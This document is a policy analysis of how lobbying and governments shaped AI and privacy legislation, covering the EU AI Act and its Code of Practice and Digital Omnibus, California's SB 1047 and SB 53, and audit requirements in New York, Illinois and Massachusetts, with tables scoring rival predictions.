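The rival explanation is that state officials and committee chairs, rather than industry, stopped the federal bills. This fits 2022 well. The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) voted unanimously to oppose that year's bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom also objected. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, which favoured the bill, cites a comparison by three advocacy groups that also liked it. They found the bill stronger than California's law on 14 points, roughly equal on nine and weaker on two. If that is even roughly right, California's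 officials were probably defending their power to make rules as well as their residents' privacy. The sponsors had offered the agency a role in enforcing the federal law, but this didn't win its support.

The explanation fits 2024 less well, because the Republican leaders who stopped that year's bill shared the Chamber's objection to private suits. The two explanations predict different outcomes on preemption, which industry wanted and many state officials didn't. The officials have won on preemption every time so far.

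Nearly every business group supports the 2026 bill, but it still hasn't moved. This doesn't settle whether business unity helps a bill pass, because its drafters got that support by leaving out what Democrats wanted, and most bills need at least some Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to end debate in the Senate. The groups' unity was a result of the bill's text, so it wasn't independent evidence that the bill would pass.

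## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

National governments in the European Union can stop bills, much as House leaders in Washington stopped privacy bills that had broad support in committee. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving binding duties on AI models out of the EU's AI Act. The act became law in 2024 with binding duties, though weaker ones than the European Parliament had asked for.

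### How the rules got into the act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. The Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, each decide on amendments. Negotiators from the three bodies then hold private talks called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council both have to approve the result. In the Council, a law normally needs the votes of 15 governments whose countries have 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if their countries have more than 35%.

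The Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the draft took its checks on products from EU product safety law. The strictest rules covered "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The draft had no rules for a model that can both screen job applicants and write poems, because such a model has no single use.

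Companies were arguing about general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) attributes the later rules to the surprising arrival of powerful language models late that year. In October 2022, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small technology firms, complained that Big Tech wanted the act to exclude general-purpose AI. That December, the Council of the EU (2022) adopted a position that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to a later decision.

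After ChatGPT made the question urgent, the Parliament voted in June 2023 to impose a list of duties on every developer of a "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The law blog Inside Privacy called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

### Developers or deployers

Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model. The tool is high-risk, so the company has to show that it is safe and fair, but the company didn't choose the model's training data and usually can't inspect the model. The developer can inspect the model but doesn't know what its thousands of customers will use it for.

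Developers therefore argued that the law should regulate uses, not models. In its *Open Letter AI Act Trilogues* (2023), DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, urged negotiators not to put models into tiers with different duties. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues NTA leaders statement* (2023), 33 digital industry bodies asked them not to regulate new European developers "out of existence". The statement also cited a Commission estimate that a 50-person firm could pay over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market. Because that cost comes from the rules for products, it is also an argument for having model developers do more of the compliance work.

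If, for example, 500 companies each spent €100,000 testing the same model for bias, they would spend €50 million in total. The developer might run the tests once for €2 million and share the results. In principle, its customers could each pay it €4,000 to do this, and no law would be necessary. But small firms usually have to accept a developer's standard contract. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on these models, cited this imbalance in bargaining power as a reason not to place every duty on the companies that build applications.

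The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted the largest developers to undergo outside assessment, arguing that they would otherwise push compliance work onto their customers. In other respects, its position, set out in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, was closer to the developers'. It welcomed lighter rules for startups that train models, and its president thought the law should regulate only models that dominate the market. The alliance proposed identifying such models by thresholds for computing power and number of users. So the industry was divided mainly over rules for the largest developers.

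### Three governments and two startups

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft came to Europe in 2023 to meet senior officials. It also found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests. But it thinks two startups had the decisive influence. Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had called for more regulation in 2022 as French minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November.

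On November 19, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported on a joint paper in which the three governments called for developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the whole act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called the paper a U-turn and reported that the Commission had responded with a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

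Lobbying probably affected the governments' position. Aleph Alpha insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate only the uses of models, and the German government adopted this argument. After a dinner with President Macron, the founder of a French startup wrote that the state had announced a decision based on something he had said the week before.

But the governments also had their own reasons, since both wanted a national competitor to the American companies. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings, an internal memo in Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) argues that governments use such rules to promote national interests, while companies sometimes try to capture the rules for themselves. Both seem to have happened here. A forecaster who measured lobbies by size or spending would have underestimated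 Mistral, whose influence came from the French government's wish for it to succeed.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the big American companies lobbied less toward the end of the talks because Mistral was doing it for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether the startup had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The timing doesn't prove that it had, since both companies wanted light rules anyway.

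### From the Parliament's text to the final act

Negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so the table starts from the Parliament's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Provision | Parliament, June 2023 | Final act, 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | Weakened |
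| Model evaluation | All foundation models, with independent experts as a suggested method | Only models with systemic risk; the developer may do it | Weakened |
| Incident reporting | No duty specific to models | Models with systemic risk | Added |
| Computing threshold | None | 10²⁵ operations | Added |
| Open-source exemption | None | Exempt from documentation unless the model has systemic risk | Added |
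| Ban on unfair contract terms for small firms | Included | None | Dropped |

"Systemic risk" is the act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

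Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only GPT-4 exceeded the Act's computing-power threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that about eighteen models exceeded it by May 2026. The duties have therefore spread to more models without any amendment, because developers use more computing power each year. By contrast, regulators and courts narrowed the network-sharing duties in the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 until they had little effect.

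The final tiers look much like the DIGITAL SME Alliance's proposal, with heavier duties for the largest models, a computing threshold and lighter treatment for European startups. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine. In practice, the threshold let negotiators put the heaviest duties on an American company while sparing the European developers that had complained the most.

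The open-source exemption also helped Mistral, which had released models for anyone to download. The Mozilla Foundation, which supports open-source software, had argued for exceptions on grounds that didn't depend on national champions. Outsiders can inspect open models more easily, and a small company or research group can't bear the same compliance burden as a large company. The final exemption depends on the model's licence, not the developer's size, so large companies can use it too.

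The act lets developers do their own evaluations instead of requiring outside assessment. Spain, which chaired the Council's side of the talks, had proposed outside audits for the top tier, and the DIGITAL SME Alliance had asked for something similar. CSIS reports that the member states' negotiators were reluctant from the start to put duties on frontier developers.

The three governments still accepted binding rules. To block the rules, they would have needed a fourth government and risked losing the entire act a few months before the 2024 European elections. Documentation was also an easy concession. Stanford CRFM proposed a set of disclosures, most of them similar to the Parliament's, and rated the cost of the majority as "minimal" because developers already collected the information. These were informal estimates by outsiders and left out legal fees. All 27 governments endorsed the final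 text in February 2024.

### The Code of Practice

The act states model providers' duties broadly and leaves the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the act's duties. A company that signs can show compliance by following the code, while one that refuses has to show it in some other way.

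*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

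A forecast based on industry segments would have been partly wrong. Mistral, which had led the resistance in 2023, signed the whole code. Meta and Mistral both released open models but took opposite positions on the code. xAI accepted only the chapter written for frontier developers, so safety duties were evidently not its main objection.

The code also reintroduced outside evaluation. Signatories whose models have systemic risk must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find qualified experts. Industry argued that this went further than the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". According to CSIS, the drafters narrowed the requirement somewhat but kept it.

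That result is surprising if the campaign groups were right about the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argued that large technology companies had better access than anyone else. They may have had better access, but the drafters didn't need a majority in the Council. A company that disliked the result could also refuse to sign, which probably made the requirement easier to keep. The requirement's effect will depend on the first exception, which a developer that releases several similar models a year might use for most of them.

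The code also has deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a bill called the Digital Omnibus. Talks failed in April 2026 but produced an agreement on May 7, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties were to start. It postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

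Some manufacturers got a partial exemption, not just a delay. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that negotiators took machinery out of the act after requests from the German industrial company Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised chief executives that he would try to exempt industrial AI. The Commission still has to write similar requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

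Makers of medical devices also wanted relief but stayed under the act. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that DIGITALEUROPE complained that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are startups or small and medium-sized firms and would still face two sets of rules. Olson would have predicted this outcome, since a few large firms organise more easily than many small ones. But the machinery makers also had a head of government on their side, and one comparison can't separate the two effects. According to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026), even Germany had hoped for more.

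The Parliament and the Council also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Reuters describes it as a response to images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The amendment set a start date of December 2, 2026. No organised part of the industry seems to have defended the apps, and the Commission's proposal a few months earlier hadn't included a ban. So the Grok scandal explains the ban much better than lobbying does, as with the quotas in the import-surge model.

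### Why the model rules kept their dates

The simplest explanation for the different treatment, timing, is incomplete. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2, 2025, so postponing them would have meant suspending rules already in force. But the Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them didn't begin until August 2, 2026. Legislators kept that date, though they could have postponed it along with the high-risk duties.

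The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and to national authorities that governments had been slow to set up. Neither problem affected the model rules, because the Commission alone supervises models and the code had been available for a year.

Companies also had different interests in the two sets of rules. The model rules put heavy duties on a handful of developers, mostly American, and nearly all the large ones had signed the code. The high-risk rules affect manufacturers, banks and employers in every member state, and Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that business unanimously welcomed the extra time. Lack of readiness explains the delay well, but it can't explain the permanent change for machinery. Pressure from industry and Berlin is a better explanation for that change.

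A smaller change in the amendment did affect the model rules by removing the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through a formal legal act. Such an act could have given this code general validity across the EU. Outside evaluation therefore remains a promise by the companies that signed, and the Commission has lost its most direct way of imposing the code on Meta.

### Scoring the predictions

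The table lists developers as the stronger lobby in 2023 because they had far more money and access than the DIGITAL SME Alliance. I left out the open-source exemption and the nudification ban because neither clearly set organised parts of the industry against each other.

| Provision | Stronger-lobby | Cancelling-lobbies | Deadlock | Existing-practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, 2024 act | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
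| Evaluation above the threshold, 2024 act | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Compulsory outside assessment, 2024 act | Right | Inapplicable | Right | Right |
| Outside evaluation, 2025 code | Wrong | Inapplicable | Inapplicable | Right |
| Delay of high-risk duties, 2026 | Right | Inapplicable | Wrong | Right |
| Machinery exemption, 2026 | Right | Inapplicable | Wrong | Inapplicable |

The cancelling-lobbies scores for 2024 are based on the assumption that officials wanted tiered, binding rules. The Parliament, the Commission and Spain did, but three of the largest governments didn't. Officials disagreed too much about outside assessment for the prediction to apply. In 2025 and 2026 the industry wasn't divided on the provisions in the table.

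The existing-practice prediction does better here than in the earlier cases, but two of its scores depend on how strictly I define a practice. OpenAI had let outsiders test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but no developer was submitting its models to regulator-approved auditors, so I counted outside assessment as something developers didn't yet do in 2023. By 2025 several leading developers regularly used outside testers, so I counted the code's looser requirement as existing practice. Using the same definition for both years would change one of the scores.

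The deadlock prediction was usually wrong because governments can veto an EU law and companies can't. Governments' positions therefore explain more of the outcome than companies' resources do. Mistral needed the French government's support, and the machinery makers had the German government's. Political scientists' models of EU bargaining start from governments' positions and voting weights, which are public and hard to adjust after the fact. In November 2023 a forecaster could have looked up both and seen that the opponents were one government short of a blocking minority.

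## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's governor can block a bill alone, whereas blocking the EU's AI Act would have taken four governments. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but legislators haven't done so for more than forty years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, on September 29, 2024, and signed another, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

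### Seven provisions across two bills

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power. In CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a collection of the bill's texts and official analyses, one of the sponsors notes that no such model publicly existed yet. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms. SB 53 has the same computing threshold but no ban on release, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

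| Provision | SB 1047 before June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | All copies on the developer's or a cloud firm's machines | Only training runs and copies the developer controls | None |
| Penalties before harm | For any violation | None without harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible | Up to $1 million for breaking disclosure duties |
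| Cloud firms | Identify customers who could train a covered model; charge uniform prices | Identify customers | None |
| Outside audits | Optional scheme to accredit auditors | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety protocols | Sent to a new state office | Published with redactions | Published with redactions by the largest developers |
| Incident reports | To the new state office | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the emergency services office within 15 days |
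| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees, contractors and advisers | Only employees who work on safety risks |

The shutdown duty worried developers of open-weight models, who can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computer. Early amendments exempted some openly licensed models, but the state's Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption was hard to interpret. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) limited the duty to models under the developer's control. The next committee's analysis still quoted a letter in which Y Combinator, a startup investor, called the "kill switch" a possible backdoor ban on open models. By August the Chamber acknowledged that the amendments had helped open-source developers, but it still opposed the bill.

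After June, the shutdown duty required little of a company that runs its model only on servers it owns or rents, since it can presumably stop those servers already. Startups may have feared that the duty would later be broadened. Y Combinator's letter also complained that officials could later interpret the bill's vague language more broadly. The duty was still in the bill that reached Newsom, but Wiener left it out of SB 53.

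Legislators softened most of SB 1047 but tightened its audit requirement. The June amendments made audits compulsory from 2028, and the August amendments brought the date forward to 2026.

The maximum penalty under SB 1047 was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation is much lower, but the state doesn't have to show any harm. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework.

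### Who took which side

| Group | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then leaned in favour | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked that compliance with federal or EU commitments count |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Not on the official lists |
| Meta | Raised concerns, mainly about open models | Not on the official lists |
| Amazon and Microsoft, as cloud firms | Not on the official lists | Not on the official lists |
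| Investors (a16z, Y Combinator) | Opposed | Not on the official lists |
| Startups | Over 100 opposed, some in favour | A few in favour |
| Trade associations | Opposed | Some opposed, others sought amendments |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported | Not on the official lists |
| Unions | Supported | Supported |
| Researchers | Divided | Safety groups supported |

Among researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed SB 1047, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng opposed it.

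The official lists of supporters and opponents are unreliable for forecasting. The lists for SB 1047 omit OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Musk. a16z, Google and Meta appear in July but not in August, though a16z campaigned against the bill until the end. The final list includes the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent.

The lists do show a large drop in opposition. The final list for SB 1047 had about 160 organisations opposed and about 40 in support. For SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed nine opponents, four of which would have accepted an amended bill, and more than 50 supporters. Y Combinator wrote on behalf of dozens of startups in 2024, so some of the drop may have occurred only because nobody organised a similar letter in 2025.

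### Which amendments changed a company's position

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company changing its position in response to amendments. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended the bill. AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation* lists Anthropic's main requests: no penalties without harm or an imminent risk, no new state office, no criminal penalties and no customer checks by cloud firms.

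The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed a revised bill on August 15. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the sponsors, lists the changes. The first three requests largely succeeded, although an existing agency took over the new office's main tasks. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model had no duties. Wiener dropped the rule on uniform prices after both startups and larger companies had objected to it.

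Six days later, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it wasn't certain. It still objected to the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower rules. It also worried that the state's binding rules for auditors might draw audits away from safety, and that the attorney general could ask a court to act before any harm occurred.

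The same amendments did not change the position of any other company of comparable size. OpenAI came out against the revised bill on the same day as Anthropic's letter. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, it believed the federal government should regulate AI, an objection that no amendment to a state bill could have met. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made a similar point the next day, calling the bill premature and a duplication of federal work. Meta objected to the bill's design, warning legislators that it would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). Musk announced his support on August 26, without linking it to any amendment.

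House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also still saw substantial problems with the bill, though they acknowledged that the August changes had made it clearer and more flexible. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, six votes short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

### The veto and the expert report

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but vetoed the bill for three main reasons. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also said any such law had to rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

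TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. It favoured disclosure of safety practices, compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, wider protection for whistleblowers, and independent evaluation of models. It also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a powerful model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

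SB 53 had begun that year as a short bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added safety frameworks, incident reports and, from 2030, outside audits. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments in early September removed the audits "to address opposition concerns". They also

- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million,
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million,
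- took contractors, including outside testers, out of the whistleblower rules, and
- replaced the attorney general's power to update the bill's scope with a yearly report of recommendations.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after these amendments. Anthropic (2025) praised it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The timing suggests that the cuts helped win the endorsement, but Anthropic can't have wanted all of them, since it also asked for regulators to be able to update the rules. In 2024 it had mainly objected to enforcement before harm occurs, yet it accepted SB 53's penalties, which can apply without any harm. Those penalties mostly cover a company's own disclosures and promises, so the company has more control over whether it breaks the rules.

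The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the changes but kept asking for more. They wanted 60 days to correct violations, more flexible reporting and no special whistleblower rules for AI, but got none of these. They also quoted the expert report to argue against the revenue threshold. TechNet was seeking changes to a bill that one of its members, Anthropic, had endorsed.

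### Why one bill died and the other became law

Developers disagreed about both bills. If anything, they were more divided over SB 1047 in 2024, when Musk supported it, Anthropic leaned towards it and OpenAI opposed it. So a split among companies can't by itself explain why SB 1047 was vetoed and SB 53 became law. Opposition was much weaker in 2025, probably because SB 53 was milder.

Wiener left out of SB 53 almost everything that companies had fought hardest in SB 1047: the shutdown duty, the customer checks, the audits, and the ban on releasing dangerous models. This probably explains much of why Newsom signed the second bill after vetoing the first. But a forecaster who took his veto message literally would have expected him to veto SB 53 too. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored how a model was used. SB 53 puts most of its duties on even fewer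 developers, and it doesn't distinguish between high-risk and ordinary uses either.

The report met Newsom's demand for evidence, and it would have been awkward for him to veto a bill that its author presented as carrying out the advice of Newsom's own experts. But the final text didn't consistently follow that advice. Legislators removed the audits although the experts favoured independent evaluation, and raised the bill's revenue threshold although the experts had warned against such thresholds. They partly followed the report on whistleblowers, despite the trade associations' objections. The report therefore seems to have made it easier to sign some kind of law without determining what the law contained.

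The second and third explanations are probably both true, but two bills aren't enough to show how much each contributed. States that later enacted audit requirements provide a better test of whether SB 53 had to be so mild.

A forecaster could have anticipated Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He vetoed roughly one in six of the bills that reached him in 2024, and twelve days before this veto he said at a conference that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose governors voice such worries before 60% of their vetoes and 5% of their signings. The chance of a veto then rises from about 17% to about 70%. A governor's public doubts about a bill should count for far more in a forecast than the number of companies listed for or against it.

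### When the drafters copy the companies

The existing-practice prediction appears to fit SB 53 very well. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, citing its own safety policy and the documents it publishes with each model. The law accepts these model documents as the required transparency report. SB 1047's safety protocols also drew on existing practice. Wiener told legislators in 2024 that he had modelled the bill's duties on the best practices of leading developers.

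If drafters copy company practice, though, the provisions that survive will match company practice whatever happens in the legislature. Suppose a bill contains ten duties, all copied from the largest firms' practices, and nine become law. The survival rate is 90%, but it can't be compared with the rate for duties that go beyond company practice, because the bill has none. Companies may still have had a great deal of influence by discouraging the sponsor from proposing such duties, and a comparison of the bill's first and final texts would miss it.

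Developers also change their practices while legislators debate. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024. Microsoft and Meta followed in February 2025, after the fight over SB 1047 and after many developers had promised governments they would publish one. Some companies may have adopted frameworks partly because they expected a law.

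The prediction is still testable where a bill requires more than companies already do. SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 would both have required outside audits of compliance, which no large developer was known to undergo. Neither audit requirement became law, which supports the prediction. But SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks, even if the company has broken no other law. Such protection wasn't industry practice, since in 2024 OpenAI had to release former employees from agreements that barred them from criticising it.

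Incident reports are harder to classify. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, developers did not routinely send such reports to a state. By September 2025, most of the largest developers had just signed the EU's Code of Practice, which has its own reporting deadlines. California's requirement would therefore have been new to them in early 2024 but was close to an existing commitment eighteen months later, though hardly any had yet filed a report.

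The surviving duties may have passed because they cost developers little, rather than because developers already practiced them. A whistleblower channel is cheap for a large developer, and the September amendments limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases where someone is hurt. In the yes-or-no version of the protection-for-sale model, a duty can pass because it costs its opponents little, and existing practice is only one reason the cost might be low. However, costs are harder to observe than practices, so a forecaster who uses costs instead has a better theory but measures its inputs less reliably.

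For a fair test, a forecaster would have to use published documents to record what each large developer does before the bill's first draft appears. The forecaster would then score only the duties that go beyond those practices or on which developers differ.

### Scoring the predictions

The table lists the stronger lobby as the opponents in 2024 and the trade associations in 2025. It omits the customer checks because no part of the industry clearly defended them.

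| Provision | Stronger-lobby | Cancelling-lobbies | Deadlock | Existing-practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown duty, SB 1047 | Right | Inapplicable | Right | Wrong |
| Safety protocols, SB 1047 | Right | Inapplicable | Right | Wrong |
| Outside audits, SB 1047 | Right | Inapplicable | Right | Right |
| Safety frameworks, SB 53 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Incident reports, SB 53 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
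| Whistleblower protection, SB 53 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Outside audits, SB 53 | Right | Inapplicable | Right | Right |

The same veto decided the outcomes in the first three rows, so they count as one observation. The prediction that opposing lobbies cancel out doesn't apply to them because the legislature and the governor wanted different things. It doesn't apply to SB 53's audits either, because no large company campaigned for them.

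The stronger-lobby prediction counts as right for SB 53's frameworks because the trade associations objected to the level of detail and got it reduced. Their demands on whistleblowers and reporting deadlines mostly failed, although they won narrower definitions. Giving those definitions more weight would change two scores. The existing-practice score for incident reports would also change if a recent promise to European regulators counted as practice.

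The deadlock prediction was wrong about SB 1047 until the last step. Both chambers passed the bill although most of the industry opposed it, and Governor Newsom then vetoed it. For the theory to hold, opponents must persuade whoever holds the veto. In 2025 they either failed to persuade Newsom, who signed SB 53, or no longer tried very hard.

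## Outside audits in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

California legislators removed the outside audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, a similar safety bill, lost its audit requirement before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require audits. Later that month the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter version, which was still in negotiation in early December. Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers in all four states, so party control can't explain why only Illinois has enacted an audit requirement.

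### Checking promises and checking models

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test how much every new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 70%. A compliance auditor checks the records to see whether the developer kept these promises. A developer that kept them passes the audit even if the 70% limit is dangerously high. An evaluator examines the model itself and can conclude that the limit is wrong.

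Illinois requires only the compliance audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material deviation from the law's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this audit "relatively modest" and points out that some developers' frameworks are too vague to audit. For example, a company can't violate a commitment that says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

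*Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026) has a similar yearly audit and adds an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk, judge how far the models could automate AI research, and state whether they disagree with the developer's own risk report. They would publish their findings themselves. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development.

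| | New York, as signed | Illinois, as signed | Massachusetts Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Optional | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2027 |
| Independent evaluation of models | Optional | Optional | At least every 120 days from 2027 |
| Publication | Developer discloses whether it used outside reviewers | Developer publishes a summary and redacted report | Evaluator publishes its own report |

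A developer would need at least four outside engagements a year in Massachusetts and one in Illinois. At $2 million each, these would cost at least $8 million in Massachusetts and $2 million in Illinois, or 1.3% and 0.3% of revenue for a company with $600 million in sales. Evaluations would probably cost more than audits, so the gap may be wider.

### New York takes the audit out

It isn't clear when New York dropped the audit requirement. NYU Stern says the legislature passed it and that it disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. CSIS says it was in the bill's initial version, met fierce opposition and was gone from the signed text. If legislators removed it before the June 2025 vote, the sponsors made the concession to get the bill through. If it was removed after the vote, the governor's office was probably the place to lobby.

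New York's governors can bargain over single provisions more easily than California's. The governor and legislative leaders often agree on changes before a bill is signed, and the legislature enacts them the following year. Forecasters therefore have to estimate what will remain of a New York bill after the governor's negotiations, even when both chambers have passed it.

CSIS reports that the final text dropped whistleblower protections as well as the audit, and replaced a threshold based on the cost of computing with the $500 million revenue threshold from SB 53. It also dropped a rule aimed at distilled models, which developers train cheaply on the output of larger ones. These changes brought the text much closer to California's law, so the negotiators may have wanted two matching state laws more than they disliked audits.

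Trade associations affiliated with Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic took no formal position on the version that passed in June, though its co-founder Jack Clark criticised large fines for minor violations. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the signed act, which no longer required audits. No large developer is known to have campaigned for the audit requirement.

### Illinois keeps it

In mid-May 2026, when SB 315 was in committee, Illinois Senate Democrats described audits as part of the bill. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. TechNet did not support it, and its representative told a committee on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry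 Association also objected that certified auditors and agreed methods didn't exist yet. Daniel Didech, a House sponsor, said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits.

The Senate passed the bill by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Amendments had clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets, partly to meet concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a safety group. Legislators also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and added that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue. Latham & Watkins (2026) puts the maximum penalty, which only the attorney general can seek, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6.

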